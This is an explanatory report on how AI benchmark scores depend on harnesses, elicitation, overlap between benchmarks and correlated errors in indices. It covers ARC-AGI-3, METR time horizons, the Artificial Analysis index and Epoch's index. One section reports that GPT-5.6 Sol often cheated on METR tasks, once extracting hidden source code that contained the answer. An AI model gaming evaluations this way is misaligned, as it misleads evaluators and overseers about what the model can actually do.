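Extra attempts raise a model's score if the best one counts. A model that solves a task half the time averages 50%, but its chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 87.5%. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of 36 AI research tasks, with three scaffolds. The ranking of the models never changed. But Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.055 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the scaffold made for it than with Claude Code, while no model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035. A dashboard that shows only the best attempt could therefore hide part of the scaffold's effect on a model's consistency.

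### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The first, the Standard harness, gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the levels match. At "max", Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, and at "high" it scored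 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game from scratch each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later supported the same conclusion.

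Astra's two scores made it easy to exaggerate the model's progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored on a different harness. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement is still very large, but it is 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI recommends evaluations that use the settings of its own products, because these best match how people use the models. ARC Prize wants a common interface for comparing companies' models, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The 99.9% is more relevant to someone building a product on Astra with OpenAI's settings, and the 62.7% is a better starting point for comparing Astra with another company's model.

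### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June, METR (2026) reported three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

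Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. If the evaluator discards the four attempts, it is three out of six, or 50%. For Sol, METR's estimates under these rules were:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
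| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The standard rule treats every task on which Sol cheated as one it couldn't have solved honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting the cheating as success is too generous if Sol cheated because it couldn't solve the task honestly. Discarding those attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

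The rule on cheating also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know how much the figure depended on the treatment of cheating.

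### Bringing out a model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into bringing out a model's best performance, such as through better prompts, more suitable tools, a different scaffold or extra training on the task. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists all of these and ties the effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. If criminals would spend a month improving their prompts, a test with one generic prompt could miss what they would achieve.

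Elicitation matters most for interpreting failures. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the setup got in the way, whereas solving a new problem without cheating shows that the model can solve it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, that models which fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with better support. *Frontier Lag* argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation describes only a test configuration.

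A fully automated suite usually tests every model with the same setup, which can suit one model better than another. Suppose model A would score 70 with setup X and 78 with setup Y, while model B would score 74 and 75. A suite that uses X puts B ahead by four points, although A would lead by three with Y, the better setup for both. The ranking is repeatable and the conditions are identical, but the suite understates A by eight points and B by only one. If the suite uses X for all its benchmarks, A may be at a disadvantage on every one.

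Running the suite again with the same setup would not reveal that the setup had lowered the score. Epoch AI's 16 runs of GPQA Diamond show how much a score varies within one setup. The error bar could be just as narrow if the setup had lowered the score by eight points.

A generic setup doesn't always hold models back, however. In February, METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, for GPT-5. Neither product did significantly better. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the result. But METR had already partly fitted its setup to the models. It used a different scaffold for each, and preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better with the one it got.

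METR also read the records of tasks where the products did much worse than its own scaffolds. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. A fully automated suite would have counted those answers as failures unless someone had written a check for that fault.

Tuning the setup for each model creates the opposite risk. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good setups, the model's true score is 70, and chance moves each result by a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten results will average between 74 and 75. A developer that spends longer tuning the setup for its own model than for its competitor's will also gain an advantage unrelated to the models themselves. One remedy is to choose the setup on one group of tasks and report the score on another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) did this when it compared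 choosing one scaffold for all ten models with choosing a scaffold for each model.

Epoch AI recommends using a standardised scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess what the best systems can do. The second approach takes more work and is harder to reproduce. It is still the better choice for a regulator who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous, because a low score from a generic setup is weak evidence that the model can't. For a company choosing between two models to run in the same scaffold, the most useful test uses that scaffold, even if both models could do better in a different one.

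## How many separate abilities a suite measures

Suppose a suite scores each model on 20 benchmarks. If the models rank in the same order on all 20, then 19 of the benchmarks add nothing to the ranking, whereas a changing order means the benchmarks measure different strengths. Researchers can estimate where a real suite falls between these extremes by analysing a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The second premise of the case against suites, that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, depends largely on such analyses.

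### From a table of scores to effective dimensionality

Four invented models and two invented benchmarks are enough to show the method:

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 |

The analyst first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The average is 65 for A and 45 for B, and the standard deviation is 11.2 for both. Model 1 scores −1.34 on both benchmarks and model 4 scores 1.34 on both. Model 2 scores −0.45 on A and 0.45 on B, and model 3 the reverse. Standardising removes the difference in difficulty between A and B, so the new scores show only how each model compares with the others.

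To get the correlation, the analyst multiplies each model's two standardised scores and averages the four products, which are 1.8, −0.2, −0.2 and 1.8. The result is 0.8, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means perfect opposition.

A suite of 20 benchmarks has 190 pairwise correlations, which principal component analysis can summarise. It finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. In the example, the first of these components is the sum of a model's two standardised scores, and the second is the difference between them. Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, and the eigenvalues of standardised scores add up to the number of benchmarks. Here they are 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 90% of the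 variation.

The other 10% can still matter. Models 2 and 3 have the same sum, and only the second component separates them. Someone choosing between those two needs to know whether the job is more like A or B.

Effective dimensionality, or ED, condenses the eigenvalues into an estimate of how many independent directions of difference the scores contain:

ED = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

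For the four models, the ED is 2² / (1.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.2. It would be 2 if A and B were uncorrelated, because both eigenvalues would be 1, and it would be 1 if they were perfectly correlated.

The formula becomes simpler if every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation. With K benchmarks and a correlation of r, one eigenvalue is 1 + (K − 1)r and the rest are 1 − r, which gives:

ED = K / (1 + (K − 1)r²)

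If every pair of six benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, one eigenvalue is 4.5 and the other five are 0.3, so the ED is 36 / 20.7, or about 1.7. Correlations vary between pairs in a real suite, but this example shows how little extra benchmarks add when they overlap strongly.

| Correlation between every pair | ED of 6 benchmarks | ED of 20 benchmarks | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
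| 0.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The limit is 1/r². At a correlation of 0.7, a publisher could add benchmarks indefinitely without raising the ED above about 2.0.

A suite with an ED near two could measure one ability or many. In the illustration, one shared factor accounts for 70% of the variation on each benchmark, and the other 30% belongs to that benchmark alone. That 30% could be random error, or it could be a real skill that no other benchmark in the suite tests. With 20 benchmarks the ED is 1.9 in both cases, because it measures how concentrated the differences between models are, not how many abilities the suite tests. To tell error from skill, an evaluator has to test the models again and see whether the same differences return.

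### How much real suites overlap

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated the ED of 22 benchmarks from more than 8,400 model evaluations. Where they could, they used individual items, recording whether each model passed or failed an item and subtracting the share of models that passed it. They did not standardise the scores, so an item or benchmark on which models differ widely counts for more than it would in the example above.

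Sha and Zhao also analysed the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the retired ranking of freely downloadable models, which covered 4,576 models and six benchmarks. Its ED was 1.7 out of a possible 6, and ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 in seven subgroups of models, such as a single model family or size range. The two benchmarks that overlapped most were BBH, a set of hard puzzles selected from BIG-bench, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The correlation between their rankings was 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in the subgroups. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, changed it by 0.30.

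The paper divides the ED of 1.7 by 6 and concludes that only 28% of the six scores carry independent information. This treats the ED as a literal count, which the paper warns against elsewhere. Its stronger points are that the average counts BBH and MMLU-Pro as two benchmarks although they rank models almost identically, and that changing the weights often changes which model ranks first.

A benchmark's own categories can overlap just as much. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard uses 20 categories to test whether models can give correct instructions to other software. When Sha and Zhao grouped the categories by how 109 models performed on them, they found only seven groups. One group held simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. Across 1,000 individual items, the ED was 1.5. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to economics, and the average correlation between scores on two subjects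 was 0.95. The ED of the subject scores was 1.1.

Categories that rank models identically can still be worth reporting separately. Suppose every model scores 50 points lower on law than on psychology. The correlation could be perfect, because standardising removes the gap, yet the separate scores would show a law firm that none of the models does well on law. ED therefore measures how much extra benchmarks help to tell models apart, not how much they show about the level of performance.

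BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, had the highest ED, at 29, even though it is described as testing only one thing. A hundred of its tasks that all used the same software library had an ED of about 18, and a hundred drawn from seven libraries had about 19, so variety of topic made almost no difference. The ED was higher because different models failed on different tasks, and a list of topics doesn't show whether that will happen.

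However, a figure like 29 is much too high, because pass-or-fail data contain a lot of random variation, which looks like extra dimensions. For the 134 agents in the SWE-bench Verified data, random results on the 500 problems would have given an ED of about 106, while the actual ED was 7.9. In simulations where Sha and Zhao knew the true number of dimensions, the ED of pass-or-fail data was too high by a factor of 1.5 to 8. For BigCodeBench, only eight components were stronger than in shuffled data. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only the first component appeared clearly in both, and the second appeared marginally.

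The ED also depends on which models are in the table. BigCodeBench's ED fell from 29 to 7 when it was calculated with ten models instead of 153. Across individual questions, MMLU-Pro had an ED of 6.8 with one set of 47 models and 20.8 with another set of 118. Both are far above the 1.1 measured across its subjects, probably in part because averaging hundreds of questions cancels much of the random variation in each one. Sha and Zhao therefore describe ED as an upper bound for a particular population of models, useful for spotting overlap and for comparing benchmarks under similar conditions.

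### One factor or eight

Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying variable, the general factor, accounts for much of the difference between people's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test batteries.

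For AI models the share is often higher. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks he relied on most: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, the mathematics test MATH and the programming test HumanEval. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

Some of that reflects progress over time. A model from 2025 will probably do better than one from 2023 on everything, so a table that mixes the two will show strong correlations even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths. After Krakauer estimated the trend in each benchmark by release date and subtracted it, the first component still accounted for 77%.

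The "fall" in his title is a drop from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. A later figure of 64% is based on four models and four benchmarks, too few for him to test. In every analysis he could test, the first component was stronger than in shuffled data, but the second was not. The drop is consistent with companies beginning to specialise, but a couple of unusual models could also have caused it.

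Krakauer also looked at what remained after he removed the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as evidence of trade-offs between skills. Most of this is a result of arithmetic. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so after it is removed, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one on another. Five remainders that add up to zero and have equal spread would have an average correlation of −0.25 whatever the models were like.

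The remaining positive correlations are more interesting because the arithmetic makes positive correlations less likely. MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which could mean that difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate abilities. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 in the first group of seven models and 0.13 in the second.

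A larger sample also produced a single factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten benchmarks and 156 models using data from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading on it of more than 0.76. (A loading measures how strongly a test goes with a factor.)

They then gave ten models tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. The correlation was 0.09 for one of the tests, in which the model sees a grid of figures and picks the missing one. That test may measure an ability that the standard benchmarks miss. But even if that figure is based on all ten models, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68.

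Haznitrama and colleagues used factor analysis. Unlike principal component analysis, it divides each score into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test, including measurement error, and builds the factors only from the shared part. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies this method to the scores of 4,395 Open LLM Leaderboard models on 19 BBH subtasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to identifying the shape that drawing code would produce. In a standard analysis, the first factor accounts for 72% of the shared variation and the second for 16%.

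The thesis argues that this dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" to replace it. In this model, size influences several capabilities, and the capabilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve that flattens near the guessing rate and near 100%. Two large factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, while a third accounts for 14% and resembles the second factor in the standard analysis. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also reports a version with the curve and without size, and its factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split can't be due to including size. When predicting results on a subtask left out of the analysis, the new factors had a lower average error than a rival method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference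 was not statistically significant.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, specialist knowledge in fields such as medicine, and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number by keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 and requiring the set to account for 85% of the variation. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number, but the result was fairly stable. The same factors returned when they left out 30% of the models at random, and removing any single task barely changed them.

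Some of the eight factors are much better defined than others. The tasks most closely associated with general language understanding have loadings of about 0.85, while no task has a loading above 0.38 on the factor called social and ethical judgment. Language models helped choose the names, and a factor may not measure what its name describes.

| Source of the scores | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor | Other sizeable factors |
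|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks | 76% | not tested |
| Published reports | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% without the time trend | none stronger than chance |
| Artificial Analysis | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% | none stronger than chance |
| BBH results | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 72% of shared variation, or 41% with the S-shaped curve | one, or two with the curve |
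| Maimon and colleagues' own tests | 60 | 44 tasks | not given | seven |

One factor and eight factors can both be fair descriptions. Maimon and colleagues used a more varied set of tasks, including summaries and conversations, which leaves more room for separate factors. Analysts can also rotate factors, which means describing the same differences along other axes. The sum of the scores accounts for 90% of the variation among the four models in the first example, but an analyst could equally describe them by "skill at A" and "skill at B", which would account for 50% each. Both descriptions keep all the information, but the models appear to have one general ability under the first and two specific abilities under the second.

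### Why scores rise and fall together

A general factor summarises correlations without identifying their cause. Krakauer recalls that Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson had another explanation for the human results as early as 1916. If every test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them, their scores will be correlated even if no general ability exists.

The optimistic reading is that AI models differ in a general ability, such as working through unfamiliar problems, and that each benchmark partly measures it. A suite would then support predictions about untested tasks. In the illustration with correlations of 0.7, a model's standing on the shared factor would correlate at 0.84 with its score on a further benchmark of the same kind. This would supply part of the missing argument that connects the tested tasks to a new one, such as processing insurance claims.

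Several checks indicate that the correlations reflect more than general progress. They remain strong after Krakauer removes the time trend. Among the 19 BBH subtasks, the average correlation is still 0.48, down from 0.64, after controlling for model size. Maimon and colleagues also treated each of 20 models in turn as new and used its scores on 12 tasks to predict its results on all 44. The average squared error was 0.095 on standardised scores, compared with about 1 for guessing the average every time. This is good evidence that a few tasks can stand in for many, but all the tasks came from the same collection, and the 12 were those that shared the most with the rest.

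On the sceptical reading, the correlations come from things that models or tests have in common. Model size, the most obvious of these, accounts on its own for between 12% and 52% of the variation on the BBH subtasks and 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Training data may be another, because companies train their models on much the same internet text. Krakauer adds that companies know the popular benchmarks and optimise for them. A company that puts more effort into this than its rivals will tend to gain on every benchmark.

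Sharing a test format could also make subtasks look more alike than they are. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran all the BBH subtasks as multiple-choice questions and took the option the model rated most probable as its answer. In the cybersecurity audit, reading answers this way greatly raised one model's score and greatly lowered another's. If it had similar effects on BBH, it would push a model's scores up or down on all 19 subtasks together.

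Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. MRPC and QNLI both require yes-or-no judgements about a pair of texts. In MRPC the judgement is whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QNLI it is whether a sentence answers a question. Yet Maimon and colleagues found that the two belong to different factors.

The effect of size is harder to assess. If larger models score higher because they reason better, then removing the effect of size from the data also removes some of that ability. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 could mean that the analysis removed a distortion, or that it removed part of what the benchmarks were supposed to measure. The leaderboard's 4,576 entries also use only 64 architectures, so many of the models are closely related, and their scores don't amount to thousands of independent observations.

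The two readings lead to different predictions in unusual cases. Suppose a developer trains a small model on a huge number of exam-style questions, and its scores rise on every benchmark in a suite. The model should also get better at insurance claims if the common cause of high scores is a general ability, but not if it is familiarity with exams. The benchmark scores look the same either way, so adding more benchmarks of the same type can't show which reading is right. The evaluator has to test the model on insurance claims, or at least on something that shares neither the format nor the likely training data of the suite.

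A purchaser may not need to know why a high suite score predicts good results. If large models have done better at nearly everything because of their size, the score will keep predicting good results as long as developers build models in roughly the same way. The prediction becomes unsafe when a developer does something different, and the suite scores alone may not show that this has happened.

### When two benchmarks stop agreeing

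Tests that rank past models in the same order can still measure different things. Sha and Zhao make this point about individual items, two of which may test distinct abilities that current models happen to gain together. Similarly, runners who are fast over 100 metres tend to be fast over 200, but a change in training need not improve both times equally.

In their data, the correlation between MATH and MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries, depends on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, it was about 0.5. Among the 188 models with public scores for every subtask, it was −0.64 (95% interval −0.71 to −0.54), meaning that models that were better at mathematics were usually worse at the stories. All 15 pairs of benchmarks had positive correlations in the full set, but six had clearly negative ones among the 188. The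 correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro stayed at 0.96.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mostly to differences in model size between the two groups, but their own figures make that doubtful. After they adjusted for size, the correlation among the 188 hardly changed, at −0.63, and the correlation among the 3,502 models of known size in the full set remained positive, at 0.32. They also mention selection and training styles as possible causes, and well-known models are overrepresented among the 188.

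Selection can produce such a reversal without any change in the models. In the example with four models, the correlation between A and B was 0.8, but models 2 and 3 have the same total, and the one that is better at A is worse at B. Models with similar totals tend to show this pattern, because a model that is weaker on one test must do better on the other to reach the same total. If most well-known models have similar, fairly high overall results, selection may explain some of the negative correlation. Sha and Zhao did not test this explanation.

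People who use dashboards often want to choose between a few leading models, so weak models from two years ago are irrelevant to them. An analysis that includes the weak models will overstate how much the benchmarks overlap among the leading ones. When Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score and calculated the ED for 500 models at a time, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 higher up, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest, which means the best models differed from one another in more ways than the models just below them did.

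The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so none of these figures includes the models people now choose between. Even the very stable link between BBH and MMLU-Pro reflects how developers had built models up to then. With a correlation of 0.96, predictions of one standardised score from the other would still typically be off by 0.28 standard deviations. A developer who trained a model heavily on puzzles like those in BBH could make that error considerably larger. Anyone who had dropped MMLU-Pro from the suite as redundant would see only the higher BBH score, and could easily mistake it for a general improvement.

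## What averaging many scores can and cannot correct

Benchmark scores contain some errors that vary from test to test and some that are the same across tests. Averaging more scores reduces only the errors that vary, because they tend to cancel. A bathroom scale that reads a little high one day and a little low the next gives a good average over a month, but if it always reads two kilograms too high, the monthly average will be two kilograms too high as well.

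### Chance in a single score

Even a flawless test leaves some uncertainty, because it contains only a sample of the questions someone could ask. Suppose a model would answer 80% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so each result is either 0.2 above the average or 0.8 below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. In general it is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. Averaging n independently chosen questions divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate:

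standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.16 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points, of the true rate, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%. Halving that range would take four times as many questions.

Running the same test many times averages out the chance in the model's answers, but it takes a longer test to average out the chance in which questions the writers happened to include. If a model always solves the same 158 of the 198 questions, it will score 80% on every run, yet it could easily score 76% or 84% on another 198 questions of the same kind.

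Readers can also misjudge published error bars. The bars on Epoch AI's main charts extend one standard error either way. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who takes them for 95% intervals will be too confident.

### Why 100 benchmarks can have the error of three

Suppose a suite has n benchmarks, and a model's score on each one differs from the score its ability warrants by an error with a standard deviation of s points. Some errors affect only one benchmark, as when its answer key contains wrong answers. Others affect the whole suite, as when the evaluation harness works poorly with one model on every test. Let r be the correlation between the errors on any two benchmarks.

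The variance of the sum of n errors has two parts. Each error contributes its own variance, s², which makes ns² in total. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different errors contributes a covariance of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero as the suite grows, but r stays the same. If s is 5 points and r is 0.3, the average of 100 benchmarks has a standard error of 5 × √0.307, or about 2.8 points. Someone who assumes the errors are independent would calculate 5/√100, or 0.5 points.

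| Benchmarks in the suite | Standard error if errors were independent | Actual standard error (r = 0.3) | How often a supposed 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 95% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 28% |

Adding benchmarks makes the average more accurate, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the first few. However many the publisher adds, the standard error can't fall below 2.7 points, which is about what three benchmarks with independent errors would achieve. The calculated error keeps falling, so a reader who trusts it becomes more overconfident as the suite grows. With 100 benchmarks, the calculated 95% interval would contain the true value only 28% of the time.

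Studying the scores more closely would not reveal the mistake. An analyst who doesn't know s would normally estimate it from the spread of a model's scores. An error that moves all the scores together doesn't add to that spread, so in this example the analyst would typically find a spread of 4.2 points instead of 5 and calculate a standard error of 0.42.

The value of 0.3 for r is only an illustration. An evaluator can't get the real value from the high correlations between benchmark scores, because the differences in ability that the suite is meant to detect also make scores rise together. Separating shared error from ability requires evidence from outside the suite. Even if r were only 0.05, the average of 100 benchmarks would have a standard error of 1.2 points, more than twice the calculated figure.

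Shared errors do less harm to rankings when they affect every model equally. If a strict grading program takes three points off every model, the order stays the same, but the scores are all too low. A setup that suits one company's models better than another's distorts both the scores and the ranking.

### A weighted average

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. In version 5.0.1, its four categories (Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General) each count for 25% of the total. Artificial Analysis publishes the weight and size of each evaluation on its methodology page, so readers can work out how much a model must improve on one evaluation to gain a point on the index.

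| Evaluation | What it tests | Weight | Size | Improvement worth one index point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects | 15% | 91 tasks | 133 rating points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | 15% | 132 tasks | 9 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a command line | 15% | 70 tasks | 5 tasks |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and avoiding made-up answers | 15% | 3,000 questions | 300 right answers |
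| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work on a command line | 10% | 66 tasks | 7 tasks |
| CritPt v2 | Physics problems | 10% | 40 problems | 4 problems |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 1,000 questions | 100 questions |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 657 tasks | 131 tasks |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | 100 tasks | 20 tasks |

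AA-Briefcase gives each model an Elo rating, the kind of relative score that chess players have. AI judges compare pairs of submissions and check each one against a list of requirements, and a formula turns the results into the rating. To convert the rating to a percentage for the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. The company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later don't change its total.

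Artificial Analysis deals with missing scores mainly by preventing them. It runs the tests itself, retries a failed request up to 30 times, and reviews by hand any question that still fails. It doesn't publish a result if persistent failures have caused problems. But it accepts some gaps. A model that can't read images receives only the text of the documents in GDP.pdf, and an AutomationBench-AA task that ends in an error scores zero.

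The company estimates that the 95% interval for its index is less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats with certain models. Repeats don't measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which matters here because several heavily weighted evaluations have few questions. Using the standard error formula for a percentage, the choice of questions in the eight evaluations other than AA-Briefcase could give the index a standard error of up to 1.5 points, or a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Some of this error cancels when two models answer the same questions, so a comparison between them is more certain than a single model's score.

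Scores can also share errors. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis began using one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to grade three of its evaluations, which later made up 30% of version 4.3. If Luna scores a certain style of answer too highly, a model with that style gains on all three.

A single total also hides how a model scored in each category. Raschka, who publishes profiles of models by category, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 31.7 for General, 18.9 for Coding and 13.0 for Science, for a total of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total on the index but twice the Science score.

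### A curve that links benchmarks

Comparing models by their average scores is unfair when they were given different tests. If model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, its average is 60%. If model B is given only the easy test and scores 85%, its average is higher than A's even though it did worse on the only test they share.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as an aggregate measure of capability, avoids this by fitting a logistic curve to each benchmark. Every model has an ability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the ability needed to score 50%, and a slope a, which sets how steeply scores rise with ability:

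expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and another has 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 would be expected to score 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. A model tested only on the harder benchmark that scores 27% therefore gets the same ability estimate, 150, as a model tested only on the easier one that scores 73%. Fitting all the curves and abilities together allows comparisons between models with no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks.

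This method leaves missing scores out of the average instead of counting them as zero. The estimate can still be biased if scores are not missing at random. For example, if developers tend to leave out their worst results, the remaining scores will make their models look too capable.

Epoch AI lists a low and a high bound beside each model's index value. These bounds can widen when a model has few scores or when its scores imply different levels of ability. They can't reveal an error that has raised all of a model's scores together, because those scores will agree with each other.

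Some people average the indices themselves. Vyas, in *LLM Benchmark Results*, averages an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index with Epoch AI's index and two other scores, and reduces the weight of Epoch AI's index for models with wide intervals. If the interval is 4 units wide and the models' scores span 40 units, the weight falls from 30% to 27%. Giving uncertain values less weight is sensible, but indices that use the same benchmarks or the same kind of grader share errors, so an average of four such indices is less reliable than an average of four independent ones.

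### GPT-6 Astra's lost points

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described its index as a metric for "tracking AI progress". Three months later, a new model showed how hard that is when the set of tests changes.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, the model scored 61 on the index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that the two models performed similarly but that Astra used fewer tokens. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had little room left to improve on it, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3, released later that month, included a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and a new test of business workflows. On that version, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 and Sol 47.

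Astra lost eight points and gained a six-point lead, although neither model had changed. The totals fell because the tests were harder, and the lead comes from tests on which the two models differ. For instance, Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, so that gap accounts for 1.9 of the six points. Someone who compared Astra's 53 with Sol's old 61 would have concluded that OpenAI's new model was much worse than its old one.

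Some users suspected Artificial Analysis of changing the index because the tie looked absurd. The company says it brought forward changes planned for version 5, and that each is justified on its own merits. A benchmark with thousands of source files takes more than a day to build, so the new material was probably in preparation before Astra appeared, although the company could still choose when to introduce it. The episode still weakens one argument for the index, because if a publisher revises its tests after a surprising result, agreement between the new ranking and users' own experience no longer independently confirms either.

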